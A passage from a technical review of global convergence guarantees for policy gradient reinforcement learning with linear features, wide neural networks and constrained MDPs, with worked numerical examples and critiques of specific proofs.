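with a quadratic penalty, plus terms for errors in the estimates and in each round's optimisation. The number of states does not appear. For γ = 0.9, two actions and C = 10, bringing the first term below 1 takes about 150 million rounds, ignoring constants. With the entropy penalty, the exponent is 2/7 instead of 2/3, and the number rises to about 10¹⁹.

Two of the theorem's assumptions limit how it applies to neural networks. The first is that the policy class is convex, meaning that averaging the action probabilities of any two policies in the class gives another policy in the class. Averaging the outputs of two networks of a given size usually gives a policy that no network of that size can represent. The class of threshold rules is not convex either, so the closure condition covers some classes that this theorem does not. The second assumption is that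 each round nearly solves its optimisation problem over the class. For a network, this problem is non-convex, and the theorem does not show that training nearly solves it.

### Whether approximation error is the right quantity

Several of these bounds contain an approximation error that vanishes only if the class can represent the advantages exactly. A large error makes the bound weak, but does not show that training fails. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2023) and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) study this in bandits where each arm has a fixed feature vector and the policy is a softmax of linear scores. The approximation error is then the distance between the vector of mean rewards and the closest vector that a linear function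 of the features can produce.

Lin and colleagues give four examples for plain softmax gradient ascent with exact gradients. The table lists the arms from best to worst. The second error column gives the error when the linear function can include a constant.

| Example | Feature vectors | Mean rewards | Error | Error with a constant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,−2), (−1,0), (0,1), (2,0) | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 14.23 | 0.32 | finds the best arm from every start |
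| 2 | (0,−2), (0,1), (−1,0), (2,0) | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 14.32 | 1.58 | fails from some starts |
| 3 | (8,0), (4,2), (2,0) | 12, 8, 3 | 0 | 0 | finds the best arm from every start |
| 4 | (8,0), (2,5), (2,1) | 12, 8, 4 | 0 | 0 | fails from some starts |

In Example 1, gradient ascent converges despite an error of 14.23, which is large given that no policy can fall more than 3 short of the optimum. The weights (−1,−1) give the arms scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, the same order as their rewards. Whenever such weights exist, each gradient step moves the parameters further in their direction, because scores and rewards that put the arms in the same order have a non-negative covariance under every policy. Convergence can still be very slow. In one run by Mei and colleagues, softmax ascent took 8.5 million updates to approach the best arm, while a version of the natural gradient took 85 from the same start.

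Example 2 swaps the features of the second and third arms, so no linear function ranks the arms correctly. The best arm's score is −2θ₂ and the second arm's is θ₂. A direct calculation shows that once θ₂ reaches 1, every gradient step increases it further, whatever the step size and the value of θ₁. From then on, the policy is at least e³ ≈ 20 times as likely to choose the second arm as the best arm.

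The similar errors in Examples 1 and 2 are weaker evidence than they appear. Adding a constant to all rewards does not affect softmax gradient ascent, but it changes the approximation error as both papers define it. Almost all of the 14.23 and 14.32 comes from the rewards' average of 7.5, which the features cannot reproduce. If the fit includes a constant, the error in Example 2 is five times that in Example 1. In Example 1, the best such fit misses each reward by at most 0.2. Neighbouring rewards differ by 1, so any fit that misses each reward by less than 0.5 must rank the arms correctly. A small enough error therefore guarantees the right order, but the order can be right or wrong when the error is large.

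Examples 3 and 4 avoid this objection, because the features represent the rewards exactly in both. Suppose the policy nearly always picks the second arm. To suppress the worst arm in favour of the second, gradient ascent moves the parameters along the second arm's feature vector minus the worst arm's. In Example 3 this difference is (2,2), and a step in its direction raises the scores of the best, second and worst arms by 16, 12 and 4 units, so the best arm gains the most. In Example 4 the difference is (0,4) and the scores rise by 0, 20 and 4, so suppressing the worst arm makes the best arm less likely relative to both others. To leading order, once the worst arm is more than about ten times as likely as the best, the best arm keeps becoming less likely and the policy converges to the second.

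For three arms, Lin and colleagues require the right ranking and a positive inner product between φ₂ − φ₃ and φ₁ − φ₃, where φᵢ is the feature vector of the i-th best arm. This inner product is 12 in Example 3 and −4 in Example 4. For more arms, they require similar inequalities for every relevant triple, all of which a tabular policy satisfies.

This condition replaces an earlier one from Mei and colleagues, who stated that softmax ascent converges if some linear function of the features ranks the rewards correctly and each feature vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other. Lin and colleagues report that Mei and colleagues later found a counterexample. The new condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Mei and colleagues give a six-armed example in which softmax ascent reached the best arm even though no linear function of the features ranks the rewards correctly,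 but they show only one starting point.

Lin and colleagues prove convergence under the same condition when rewards are noisy, for any constant learning rate. If the rate is small enough, the expected shortfall after T updates is of order 1/T, but the constant factor can be very large, as in the tabular case.

Mei and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a simplified natural gradient update to find the best arm from every starting point. The update fits the rewards by ordinary least squares, weighting every arm equally, and adds the coefficients to the parameters. The condition is that the best arm has a strictly higher fitted reward than every other arm; the order of the other arms does not matter. When the condition holds, convergence is exponentially fast. The update succeeds on Example 2, where softmax ascent can fail.

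The update that fits raw rewards fails on a variant of Example 1 with the features of the first two arms swapped, where softmax ascent succeeds. The fitted rewards are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, which ranks the second arm highest. This failure also depends on the constant added to the rewards. Subtracting 7.5 from every reward changes the fitted values to 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 and −1.8, and the same update then finds the best arm. A natural gradient that fits advantages, as in compatible function approximation, does not depend on the constant, so the example provides little evidence about that method.

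All these results assume a single state and features that stay fixed during training, whereas a neural network's features can change. Both papers leave problems with many states to later work, and the two-state problem rules out the simplest extension. Under the optimal policy, going right has the higher action value in both states, and one shared score reproduces that ranking. Gradient ascent can still end at always-left, because the gradient depends on the current policy's action values. Under always-left, going left has the higher action value in one state and going right has the higher value in the other.

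A ranking condition for such problems would therefore have to hold for the action values of every policy that training might produce. Suppose that for each of these policies, some setting of the scores ranked the best action first in every state. Multiplying those scores by a large enough number would then give a policy as close as desired to the one-step improvement, so the ranking condition would amount to closure under policy improvement in the limit.

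## How universal approximation enters the proofs for wide neural networks

Closure under policy improvement is hard to establish for a neural network, and the ranking conditions above apply only to fixed features. Several papers still prove global optimality for neural policies by letting the network become very wide. They all rely on the expressive power of wide networks, but at different points in the proof, and they leave different gaps.

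| Setting | Assumption about expressive power | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy regime: the weights barely move | The action values of every policy lie within reach of the initial weights | Convergence to the global optimum at a known rate | Features stay fixed, and the widths are enormous |
| Mean-field regime: training moves a distribution over units | Combinations of units can approximate every square-integrable function | If training converges, the limit is a global optimum | No proof that training converges, and no rate |
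| Assumed optimisation | Some network comes close to the optimal policy | The best value on the training sample tends to the true optimum | No proof that training finds this best value |

### A wide network as a linear model

The networks in the lazy-regime proofs have the form

f(x;θ) = (1/√m) Σ_{i=1}^{m} b_i max(0, θ_i·x),

where x is a vector of length 1 that encodes a state and an action. Each b_i is a random sign that stays fixed. Each θ_i starts as a random vector with a length of about 1, and training keeps the full list of weights within a distance R of its starting point.

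The m units share this distance, so a typical unit moves by at most R/√m, which is 0.01 when R = 10 and m is one million. The output can still change a lot because these small contributions add up. If every unit moves by 0.01 in the direction that changes the output most, the output changes by about 5.

A unit's output is linear in its weights as long as θ_i·x keeps its sign. With 100 input coordinates, θ_i·x is typically about 0.1 in size, so moving each θ_i by 0.01 can change the sign for at most about 8% of the units at a given input. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear model whose features depend only on the random initial weights, and the approximation improves as the network widens. A softmax policy built on this network is nearly a softmax of linear scores, so the regression analysis of the natural policy gradient carries over.

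Width alone does not make this architecture a universal approximator. Because max(0,t) = (t + |t|)/2, the network is the sum of a linear function and an even function (one that takes the same value at x and −x). No such network can approximate a nonlinear odd function, such as the cube of a coordinate, on the whole unit sphere. If one coordinate of x is a positive constant, this restriction disappears because x and −x cannot both be inputs.

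### Natural gradients in the lazy regime

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) analyse an actor-critic method in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*. The actor network outputs a score f(s,a), and the policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βf(s,a)), where β sets how sharply it favours higher scores. A second network, the critic, estimates the action values by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

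Both networks have the same architecture and the same random initial weights. As neither moves far, their features stay almost equal, which makes the critic approximately compatible with the actor in the sense of Sutton and colleagues. With actor weights θ and critic weights ω, a natural gradient step of size η is then approximately

β_{i+1} θ_{i+1} = β_i θ_i + η ω_i, with β_{i+1} = β_i + η.

Since f is nearly linear in its weights, this step adds η times the estimated action value to the score βf(s,a). This is the same update that natural policy gradient makes to a tabular softmax policy.

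Under the same formula, a policy can become nearly deterministic while its weights barely move. The actor's weights are an average of the critic's past weights, so they stay within the permitted distance. Only β grows, reaching about √T after T updates. After 10,000 updates, β is about 100, so a difference of 0.1 between two network outputs becomes a difference of about 10 in the scores.

Wang and colleagues multiply returns and values by 1−γ. They prove that the best policy among the first T falls short of the global optimum by at most

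(log|A| + 9R² + M)/((1−γ)√T),

plus errors that vanish as the networks and samples grow. Here |A| is the number of actions, and M² bounds the expected squared size of the initial network's largest output. For the errors to shrink at the same rate, the width has to be of order R¹⁰T⁶, and each update needs at least on the order of m critic steps. Halving the bound takes four times as many updates and 4,096 times as many units.

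These requirements are far beyond any real network. If we assume γ = 0.9, two actions and R = 2, and ignore M and all unstated constants, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 13 million updates. By then R¹⁰T⁶ exceeds 10⁴⁵. These numbers come from the method of proof and do not show that training needs networks this large.

### Where the value functions have to lie

The theorem rests on an assumption about the action values of every policy π. For each of them there has to be a function ι, with vectors of length at most R as its values, such that

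Q^π(x) = f(x;θ₀) + ∫ 1{w·x > 0} x·ι(w) dμ(w).

Here θ₀ is the list of initial weights, μ is the distribution they are drawn from, and 1{w·x > 0} equals 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. The integral describes an infinitely wide network in which the unit that started at w has moved in the direction ι(w).

The condition places a strong restriction on the environment, although Wang and colleagues consider it mild because this class of functions is rich. Since ι(w) has length at most R, the integral is at most R/2 in size and its slope is at most R. If a vehicle moves deterministically and a policy switches from accelerating to braking at a threshold, the policy's value can jump at the threshold, and so can the action values in the states that lead there. When the action values jump, no finite R is large enough.

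Randomness in the environment can remove these jumps. The action value Q^π(s,a) depends on s and a only through the immediate reward and the distribution of the next state. If both change gradually with s and a, so does the action value of every policy, even one that switches abruptly between actions. A bounded slope is necessary for the assumption but not sufficient, because in high dimensions the class contains only much smoother functions.

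The proof assumes that the network can represent the values of arbitrary policies, then uses those values to construct the required policies. Unlike the definition of an ε-universal class, it does not require that the network can approximate an arbitrary policy.

### Plain gradients in the lazy regime

For the plain policy gradient, Wang and colleagues first prove convergence to a stationary point. The squared length of the gradient, adjusted for the limit on the weights, falls as 1/√T if the width is of order T⁸R¹⁸. They also assume that the gradient of the return varies smoothly with the weights, an assumption their natural gradient result does not require.

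A second theorem bounds how far a stationary point can be from the global optimum. With π for the stationary policy, π* for the optimal one and d for their state visits, define

w(s,a) = d^π*(s)/d^π(s) · (π*(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1).

By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall is proportional to the average of A^π(s,a)·w(s,a) over the states and actions that π produces. At a stationary point, no permitted change in the weights raises the return to first order, so the shortfall is zero if some permitted change alters the scores exactly in proportion to w. Otherwise, the shortfall is at most a constant times the error of the best fit to w.

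This condition combines expressive power with coverage of the states. In the two-state problem that starts on the left, a policy might go right with probability 0.01 in both states. For going right in the right state, the visit ratio and the ratio of action probabilities are then both 100, so w is 9,900. Representing a value this large within the class would require R to be several thousand. A policy that rarely visits the states the optimal policy visits therefore produces a function that is hard to represent.

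Wang and colleagues conclude that all stationary points are globally optimal in the limit of infinite width if w, added to the network's current output, lies in the class described above. For a fixed R, this premise conflicts with their set-up whenever some action is worse than another. Because they hold β at 1 here and no output can move by more than R from its initial value, every action keeps some probability. With two actions, R = 3 and equal initial outputs, for example, each action's probability is at least 0.0025. The return therefore stays a fixed amount below the optimum, however wide the network. To approach a deterministic optimum, R has to grow as well, which raises the required width. With the natural gradient, the growing β avoids this problem.

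### Proximal policy optimisation as repeated regression

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method in deep reinforcement learning, improves the policy in rounds and discourages large changes within a round. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version of PPO with two-layer networks in the lazy regime.

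In each round, the new policy should maximise the estimated action values minus a penalty P times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy. If the policy could be any function of the state, the solution would be to multiply each action's probability by exp(Q(s,a)/P) and renormalise. Liu and colleagues fit a network to this solution by least squares. The actor and the critic restart from the same initial weights in every round.

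Under the schedule for the penalty and the sharpness factor, the policy network after k rounds has to fit the average of the k action-value estimates so far, and the policy is a softmax of k/P times this average. An average of functions within distance R of the initial network is also within that distance, so one assumption about action values covers both networks.

Liu and colleagues state this assumption for a finite width m. Taken literally, it requires the values of every policy to be exact linear combinations of the features defined by the random initial weights. The environment determines those values before the weights are drawn, so an exact match would usually be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues state the assumption for infinite width and allow for an error at finite width, which is easier to defend.

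The best policy in K rounds comes within order 1/√K of the global optimum, where Liu and colleagues measure the return from states drawn from the optimal policy's long-run distribution. The policy network needs a width of order K⁶R¹⁰ and the critic needs one of order K²R¹⁰, both multiplied by coefficients that compare the optimal policy's visits with the current policy's. Because the networks share their initial weights, they need the same width, so the larger requirement applies to both.

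One step in the proof appears to lose a square root. A lemma converts the policy network's fitting error into an error over the states that the optimal policy visits. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound proportional to the root-mean-square fitting error, but the printed lemma uses the mean squared error, which is smaller when both are below 1. Restoring the square root keeps the 1/√K rate but raises the required width to order K¹²R¹⁰. For K = 100, the factor that depends on K grows from 10¹² to 10²⁴.

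### The density argument in the mean-field regime

In the lazy regime, a network has no advantage over a linear model with random features, because the network's features do not change. The mean-field regime divides the sum over N units by N instead of √N. If each of a million units moves by 0.01, the output changes by about 0.005 instead of 5. The units therefore have to move substantially for the network to learn anything, and this changes their features.

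As the number of units N grows, the collection of units approaches a probability distribution ν over the parameters of a single unit. Gradient ascent changes ν by moving each unit along the gradient at that unit's parameters. *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (Agazzi and Lu, 2020) studies these dynamics with an entropy bonus of weight τ.

Their proof is easiest to follow for a bandit with a continuous action a and a reward r(a). The policy π is proportional to e^{f(a)}, and the optimal regularised policy is proportional to e^{r(a)/τ}. The network is therefore optimal exactly when f equals r/τ plus a constant. A unit with output weight ω₀ and other parameters v contributes ω₀φ(a;v) to f. It moves with velocity

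F(ω₀,v) = Cov_π(∇[ω₀φ(a;v)], r(a) − τf(a)),

where the gradient is with respect to the unit's parameters and the covariance is over actions drawn from π.

Suppose the distribution ν has stopped changing. Because the velocity field is the gradient of a single function of the parameters, the velocity must be zero at every unit present. If ν also has full support, meaning that there are units near every possible parameter value, then by continuity the velocity is zero everywhere.

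Next, the proof uses the fact that a unit's contribution is proportional to its output weight. The derivative with respect to ω₀ is therefore the feature φ itself, and a zero velocity implies

∫ φ(a;v) (r(a) − τf(a) − c) π(a) da = 0 for every v,

where c is the mean of r − τf under π. The residual r − τf − c, weighted by π, is thus orthogonal to every feature that a unit could compute.

This is the first step that uses universal approximation. If linear combinations of the features are dense in L², the space of square-integrable functions, then only the zero function is orthogonal to all of the features. Since π(a) is positive for every action, the residual itself must be zero. Hence f equals r/τ plus a constant, and the policy is optimal.

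Without density, a suboptimal policy can be stationary. For example, let the actions run from 0 to 1, with reward r(a) = 1 − |2a − 1| and τ = 0.2, and suppose that the only feature is a itself. The uniform policy is stationary because the reward is symmetric about the middle and so has zero covariance with a. Its regularised value is 0.5, while the optimum is about 0.68. If the network also has units with the feature max(0, a − ½), the integral above equals −1/48 for those units, so the uniform policy is no longer stationary. The output weights of those units fall, which makes actions near 1 less likely.

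The argument still requires the distribution of units to keep its full support during training. It does so over any finite time, because a continuous flow cannot open a hole in the distribution. The units could still concentrate in the limit of infinite time, so Agazzi and Lu rule out convergence to a suboptimal point by contradiction. If the distribution were converging to such a point, the velocity field would eventually almost stop changing, and some units would lie in a region where their output weights keep growing at a nearly constant rate. This growth contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges.

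For problems with many states, the residual becomes Q^π(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) − V^π(s), and Agazzi and Lu require density in L² over states and actions jointly. They also replace full support with a weaker condition on how the units are initialized. Bounded scores give every action a positive probability, so the agent visits every region of states that some policy can reach, if only rarely. This rules out failures where the agent never learns about the right state because it never visits it, though learning can still be extremely slow.

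### What the mean-field theorem leaves open

In their main theorem, Agazzi and Lu prove that if the distribution of units converges, its limit gives the optimal policy. They do not prove that the distribution converges, and they give no rate. They call a quantitative convergence result probably the most important open question and say it remains largely out of reach even for supervised learning.

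Density in L² guarantees that wide networks can approximate the optimal scores, but not that training converges, because a limit can exist only if some distribution of units represents those scores exactly. In one dimension, a network of sigmoid units with finite average output weight has finite total variation, while a continuous reward function can oscillate so much that its total variation is infinite. Wide networks can approximate such a reward arbitrarily well, but no distribution of units with finite average weight represents it exactly. Training therefore cannot converge to any such distribution, since the theorem implies that the limit would be optimal. The theorem does not describe the policies reached during training.

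The theorem also concerns only the regularised problem. In the example above, the optimal regularised policy earns an average reward of about 0.81, while always choosing the middle action earns 1. A smaller τ narrows this gap, but without a convergence rate we can't tell how much longer training would take.

Agazzi and Lu also assume exact gradients, infinitely small steps and infinitely many units. They prove that a sufficiently wide network follows the infinite-width dynamics up to any fixed time. The required width may grow with that time, so the result does not show where a network of a given size ends up.

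The experiments used networks with 800 units, trained with τ = 0.2 on two kinds of problem. One was a bandit with actions between 0 and 1. The other had 100 states and 100 actions, where each action led to its intended state with 90% probability and otherwise to a uniformly random one. State visits were computed exactly. The gap to the optimum shrank steadily in every run, though at different rates.

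These experiments are an easy test. Agazzi and Lu generated the optimal action values from a random network with only five units, so the 800-unit network could represent them exactly. The random transitions ensured that the agent visited every state. Gradient ascent with small steps would produce the steady decrease on any smooth objective, whether or not it was converging to the global optimum. The experiments also used ReLU units, which do not satisfy the main theorem's boundedness and smoothness conditions.

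Later work obtains convergence by adding noise to the weights. *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation in the Mean-Field Regime* (Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) adds a second entropy term, for the distribution of units. It proves that if this term is strong enough, training converges exponentially fast to the unique optimum of the regularised objective. *Mean Field Langevin Actor-Critic* (Yamamoto, Oko and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of noisy dynamics for both actor and critic, and also proves exponentially fast convergence for a regularised problem.

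Strong regularisation keeps the units close to a reference distribution chosen in advance, so the resulting policy may be far from the one with the highest return. With weak noise, convergence can be very slow. The time a noisy process takes to cross a barrier of height h at noise level λ typically grows like e^{h/λ}, which is about 22,000 when h/λ = 10.

### Assuming that training finds the optimum

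Chen and Dang show that the optimum on the training sample converges to the true optimum, without analyzing the dynamics of training. They combine a statistical argument with the result described earlier, that suitable networks come close to the optimal policy even where it jumps.

Let V be the best value over all policies and V_n the best value over networks of size n. V_n cannot exceed V, because every network is a permitted policy. When n is large, V_n also cannot fall far below V, because some network comes close to the optimal policy. The proof uses the networks' expressive power only for this second bound, which requires them to approximate the optimal policy but not every policy.

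For a fixed n, a uniform law of large numbers shows that the sample average approaches the true value for all settings of the weights at once, so the two maxima, V̂ and V_n, also approach each other. The order of the limits matters because the required number of paths can depend on the size of the network. Chen and Dang do not give a formula for the number of paths or the network size.

The uniform law also bounds how much value an imperfect optimiser can lose. Suppose training stops within η of the best sample value, and sample averages differ from true values by at most δ for all weights. Then the trained policy's true value is at least V_n − η − 2δ. More data reduces δ and a larger network brings V_n closer to V, but neither necessarily reduces η.

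Chen and Dang tested the convergence on their pension problem, with yearly decisions over 30 years. The objective, in thousands of dollars, adds the expected total withdrawals to the average final wealth in the worst 5% of cases. A separate method that solves the problem on a fine grid gives a reference value of 1,605.22. They trained each network size 100 times on the same 256,000 paths, with different random initial weights.

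| Hidden layers and units per layer | Mean value reached | Standard deviation | Runs more than 1% from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 2 | 1,589.32 | 5.48 | 64% |
| 1 layer of 5 | 1,593.68 | 6.07 | 32% |
| 2 layers of 5 | 1,602.50 | 4.61 | 2% |

These figures support the part of the theorem about network size. They also measure the optimisation error, which the theorem assumes is zero. In each row of the table, all 100 runs used the same data and architecture, so they had the same best possible sample value. The standard deviation would be zero if training always reached the global optimum, so the actual spread, about 0.3% of the reference value, must come from optimisation. The spread is small here, but the state consists only of the time and the current wealth, and the largest networks have two hidden layers of five units.

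In a second experiment, Chen and Dang varied the amount of data for the largest network. With 2,560 paths, the policies averaged 1,629.41 on the training sample, above the reference value, but only 1,589.35 on new paths. The training average therefore overstated their value by about 40. With 256,000 paths, the averages were 1,607.87 on the training data and 1,606.06 on new data. The average on new data is slightly above the reference value, which is itself a numerical approximation.

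The pension networks are dozens of orders of magnitude smaller than the widths in the lazy-regime theorems, and come within about 1% of the optimum. However, the two kinds of result are hard to combine, because Chen and Dang allow small, deep networks and discontinuous policies but assume that training succeeds, while the proofs that training succeeds require very wide two-layer networks and smooth action values.

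### Networks closer to practice

The algorithms in the lazy-regime proofs differ from practical ones in other ways besides width. They train only the first of two layers and keep the weights near their starting point. They also need independent samples from the distribution of states that the current policy visits. The PPO variant of Liu and colleagues reinitializes both networks in every round, whereas practitioners continue from the current weights. It also swaps the order of the two policies in the original PPO's Kullback–Leibler penalty.

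For deep networks trained in the usual way, a general result about smooth functions still applies. Suppose the gradient of the return J changes between any two settings of the weights by at most L times the distance between them. A gradient step of size 1/L then raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L). If the return is scaled by 1−γ to lie between −1 and 1, its total rise cannot exceed 2, so after T steps the smallest squared gradient norm is at most 4L/T.

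This argument works for any number of layers and any arrangement of units, without using universal approximation. It requires a finite L, which usually means smooth activations and bounded weights. Standard bounds on L multiply the norms of the layers' weight matrices, so for 20 layers with a norm of 2 each, the bound can exceed a million. Convergence is slower when gradients are estimated from samples. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier analyses showing that REINFORCE, the basic method that estimates the gradient from sampled returns, approaches a stationary point.

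A proof has to reintroduce some condition on the policy class to get from a stationary point to the global optimum. Without one, even a run that stays at the worst policy in the class can satisfy the stationarity guarantee, as in the two-state problem with one shared probability. The result of Gaur, Bedi and colleagues for multi-layer actors and critics, mentioned in the previous section, reintroduces a condition through a bias term.

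## Constrained reinforcement learning and the duality gap

All the guarantees so far concern a single return. A common way to add safety is to give each action a cost as well as a reward and limit the expected discounted sum of the costs. Paternain and colleagues introduced the ε-universal definition for such problems, to show that replacing arbitrary policies with a neural network loses almost nothing.

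A courier chooses between two roads every day. The fast road earns a reward of 3 but passes a school, which adds a cost of 1. The slow road earns 1 and has no cost. If γ = 0.9 and the courier takes the fast road with probability p each day, the return is 10 + 20p and the expected discounted cost is 10p. With a cost budget of 2, the best choice is p = 0.2, for a return of 14. Always taking the fast road exceeds the budget by 8, and always taking the slow road earns only 10.

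Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, a constrained one may need a stochastic policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best policy can also depend on where episodes start. The constraint limits an average over time and runs, which is weaker than a limit in every state.

### The Lagrangian and its dual

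Let J(π) be the return of a policy π, C(π) its expected discounted cost and b the budget. The Lagrangian is

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − b),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as a price per unit of cost. A problem with several constraints has one multiplier for each. For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is r − λc, for a reward r and a cost c.

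The dual function d(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. It is never below P*, the best return within the budget, because the Lagrangian of a policy within the budget is at least its return. The dual problem is to find the multiplier λ that minimizes d(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between this minimum and P*. Since d is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, it is convex, even though the return is not a concave function of the policy.

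For the courier, the dual function is 30 − 8λ for λ ≤ 2 and 10 + 2λ for λ ≥ 2. Its minimum is 14, at λ = 2, so the duality gap is zero.

| Multiplier | Dual function | Policy that maximises the Lagrangian | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | always fast | 30 | 10 |
| 1.99 | 14.08 | always fast | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | any policy | 10 to 30 | 0 to 10 |
| 2.01 | 14.02 | always slow | 10 | 0 |
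| 3 | 16 | always slow | 10 | 0 |

The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which the best return increases as the budget grows. Raising the courier's budget from 2 to 3 raises the best return by 2, from 14 to 16.

Slater's condition requires some policy to meet every constraint with room to spare, which keeps the optimal multiplier finite. For a single constraint, Ding and colleagues bound the multiplier by the return that this policy gives up, divided by the part of the budget it leaves unused. Always taking the slow road gives up a return of 4 and leaves 2 of the budget unused, so the bound is 2, which is also the courier's optimal multiplier.

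### Why the gap is zero over all policies

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero whenever the rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their proof uses the fact that the return and the cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. It also uses the fact that the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also the occupancy measure of some policy.

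In a finite problem, this follows from a balance equation. A non-negative function ρ(s,a) is an occupancy measure exactly when, for every state s,

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′),

where μ is the starting distribution and P gives the transition probabilities. The equation is linear, so averages of solutions are also solutions. The policy that produces ρ chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a)/Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′). For continuous states and actions, Paternain and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Borkar.

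The two-state problem from the beginning shows how mixing occupancy measures differs from averaging action probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and a start on the left, always-left has a return of −10 and always-right a return of −2. The equal mixture of their occupancy measures puts weight 0.5 on staying on the left, 0.05 on crossing to the right and 0.45 on staying on the right. The corresponding policy crosses from the left with probability 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09 and, once on the right, stays there. Its return is −6, exactly halfway between the two original returns. Averaging the action probabilities in each state instead gives a policy that goes right half the time, and its return is −12.75, worse than that of either original policy.

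The best return P(b) is a concave function of the budget b, because mixing the best policies for two budgets gives a policy with the average cost and the average return. Some straight line therefore touches the graph of P at b and never falls below it. Slater's condition ensures that this line is not vertical. If λ is its slope, no policy's return exceeds P(b) + λ(C(π) − b), so no policy's Lagrangian exceeds P(b). The dual function at λ equals P(b), the best return within the budget.

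A restricted policy class might not contain these mixtures. If the courier can only follow a fixed rule, always fast or always slow, the best return within the budget falls to 10. The minimum of the dual function is still 14, because at every multiplier one of these two rules maximises the Lagrangian. The duality gap for this class is therefore 4.

### The gap for an ε-universal class

Let D_θ be the lowest value of the dual function when the policies come from an ε-universal class. For rewards and costs of size at most 1, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues reads

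P* ≥ D_θ ≥ P* − (1 + ‖λ_ε‖₁) · ε/(1−γ).

Here ‖λ_ε‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the problem with each constraint tightened by ε/(1−γ). The multipliers appear because the Lagrangian's reward, r − λc, can be as large as 1 + λ. A small change in the policy can therefore change the Lagrangian by up to 1 + λ times as much as it changes the return.

As the slipping agent example showed, the error term lacks a factor of 1/(1−γ), and so does the amount of tightening. The printed formula is correct if every return, cost and budget is multiplied by 1−γ. Paternain and colleagues repeat the theorem, with the same omission, in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*.

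The correction matters most when the multipliers are large. Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001, and some policy meets a single constraint with a slack of 2 but sacrifices 100 units of return. The corrected tightening is 1, which leaves a slack of 1, so the multiplier can be as large as 100. The corrected bound on the shortfall is then 101, while the printed formula gives about 0.5. Reducing the corrected bound to about 0.5 requires an ε of one in a million. If the tightening uses up all the slack, there may be no finite multiplier, in which case the theorem gives no bound.

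The theorem compares D_θ with the best return over all policies, not with the best return that the class can achieve within the budget. With the courier's two fixed rules, D_θ equals P*, but the best permitted rule earns 4 less.

A short argument solves this problem when the class is ε-universal. The best policy for the tightened constraints has an approximation in the class that exceeds those constraints by no more than the tightening, so the approximation meets the original constraints. Because P is concave, the approximation's return is within the corrected bound of P*. The class therefore contains a policy that satisfies the constraints and is nearly optimal, which establishes the first two links of the chain for constrained problems with finitely many states and actions. With continuous actions, no class of densities is usefully ε-universal, and neither argument applies.

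### Dual descent and its solver

To find the multipliers, Paternain and colleagues alternate two steps. A reinforcement learning algorithm first looks for the policy in the class that maximises the Lagrangian at the current multipliers. Each multiplier then rises in proportion to the amount by which this policy exceeds its budget, or falls in proportion to the unused part, but never below zero. For step size η, the theorem guarantees that within

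‖λ₀ − λ_θ‖²/(2ην)

updates, some multiplier vector has a dual value of at most P* + ηB/2 + δ + ν. Here λ₀ is the starting vector, λ_θ the optimal one, ν a chosen tolerance and B a bound on the squared size of the constraint violations. The lower bound on D_θ from the previous theorem completes the result.

The number of updates can be large, and each one includes a complete run of reinforcement learning. With γ = 0.99 and costs of up to 1 per step, B can be 10,000. Keeping ηB/2 at 1 then requires a step size of 0.0002, and if the optimal multiplier is 100, the guarantee with ν = 1 allows 25 million updates.

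The remaining term, δ, is the solver's error. Paternain and colleagues assume that for every vector of multipliers, the solver comes within δ of the highest Lagrangian in the class. They justify this assumption by citing the good performance of policy gradient and actor-critic methods. But this is the third link of the chain, which the previous sections could establish only under strong conditions, and here it must hold for a whole family of reward functions at once. The multipliers can also be arbitrarily large, and when they are large, even a small error in the cost becomes a large error in the Lagrangian.

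Changing the multiplier can turn an easy problem into a hard one. In the two-state problem with one shared probability θ of going right, the penalty for crossing acts as a multiplier λ on the number of crossings, with λ = 2 in the original problem. The slope of the return at θ = 0 is 19(1 − λ), so for λ below 1 gradient ascent leaves always-left and reaches the best policy. Once λ exceeds 1, always-left is a local maximum, even though always-right remains better until λ reaches 10. A solver that starts at always-left therefore has no error just below λ = 1 and an error of nearly 9 just above it.

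Even with a perfect solver, the theorem bounds only the dual value. At a multiplier of 1.99, the courier's dual value is within 0.08 of the optimum, but the policy that maximises the Lagrangian takes the fast road every day and uses five times the budget. Paternain and colleagues say their algorithm yields a feasible solution, but the theorem does not bound the constraint violations of the policy the algorithm returns.

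### Two bridges and five obstacles

Paternain and colleagues tested dual descent in the same grid world where they merged states into blocks. The agent has to cross from left to right over one of two bridges. The shortest route uses the bridge marked unsafe, and the safe bridge requires a detour. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step spent elsewhere, and it has to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability.

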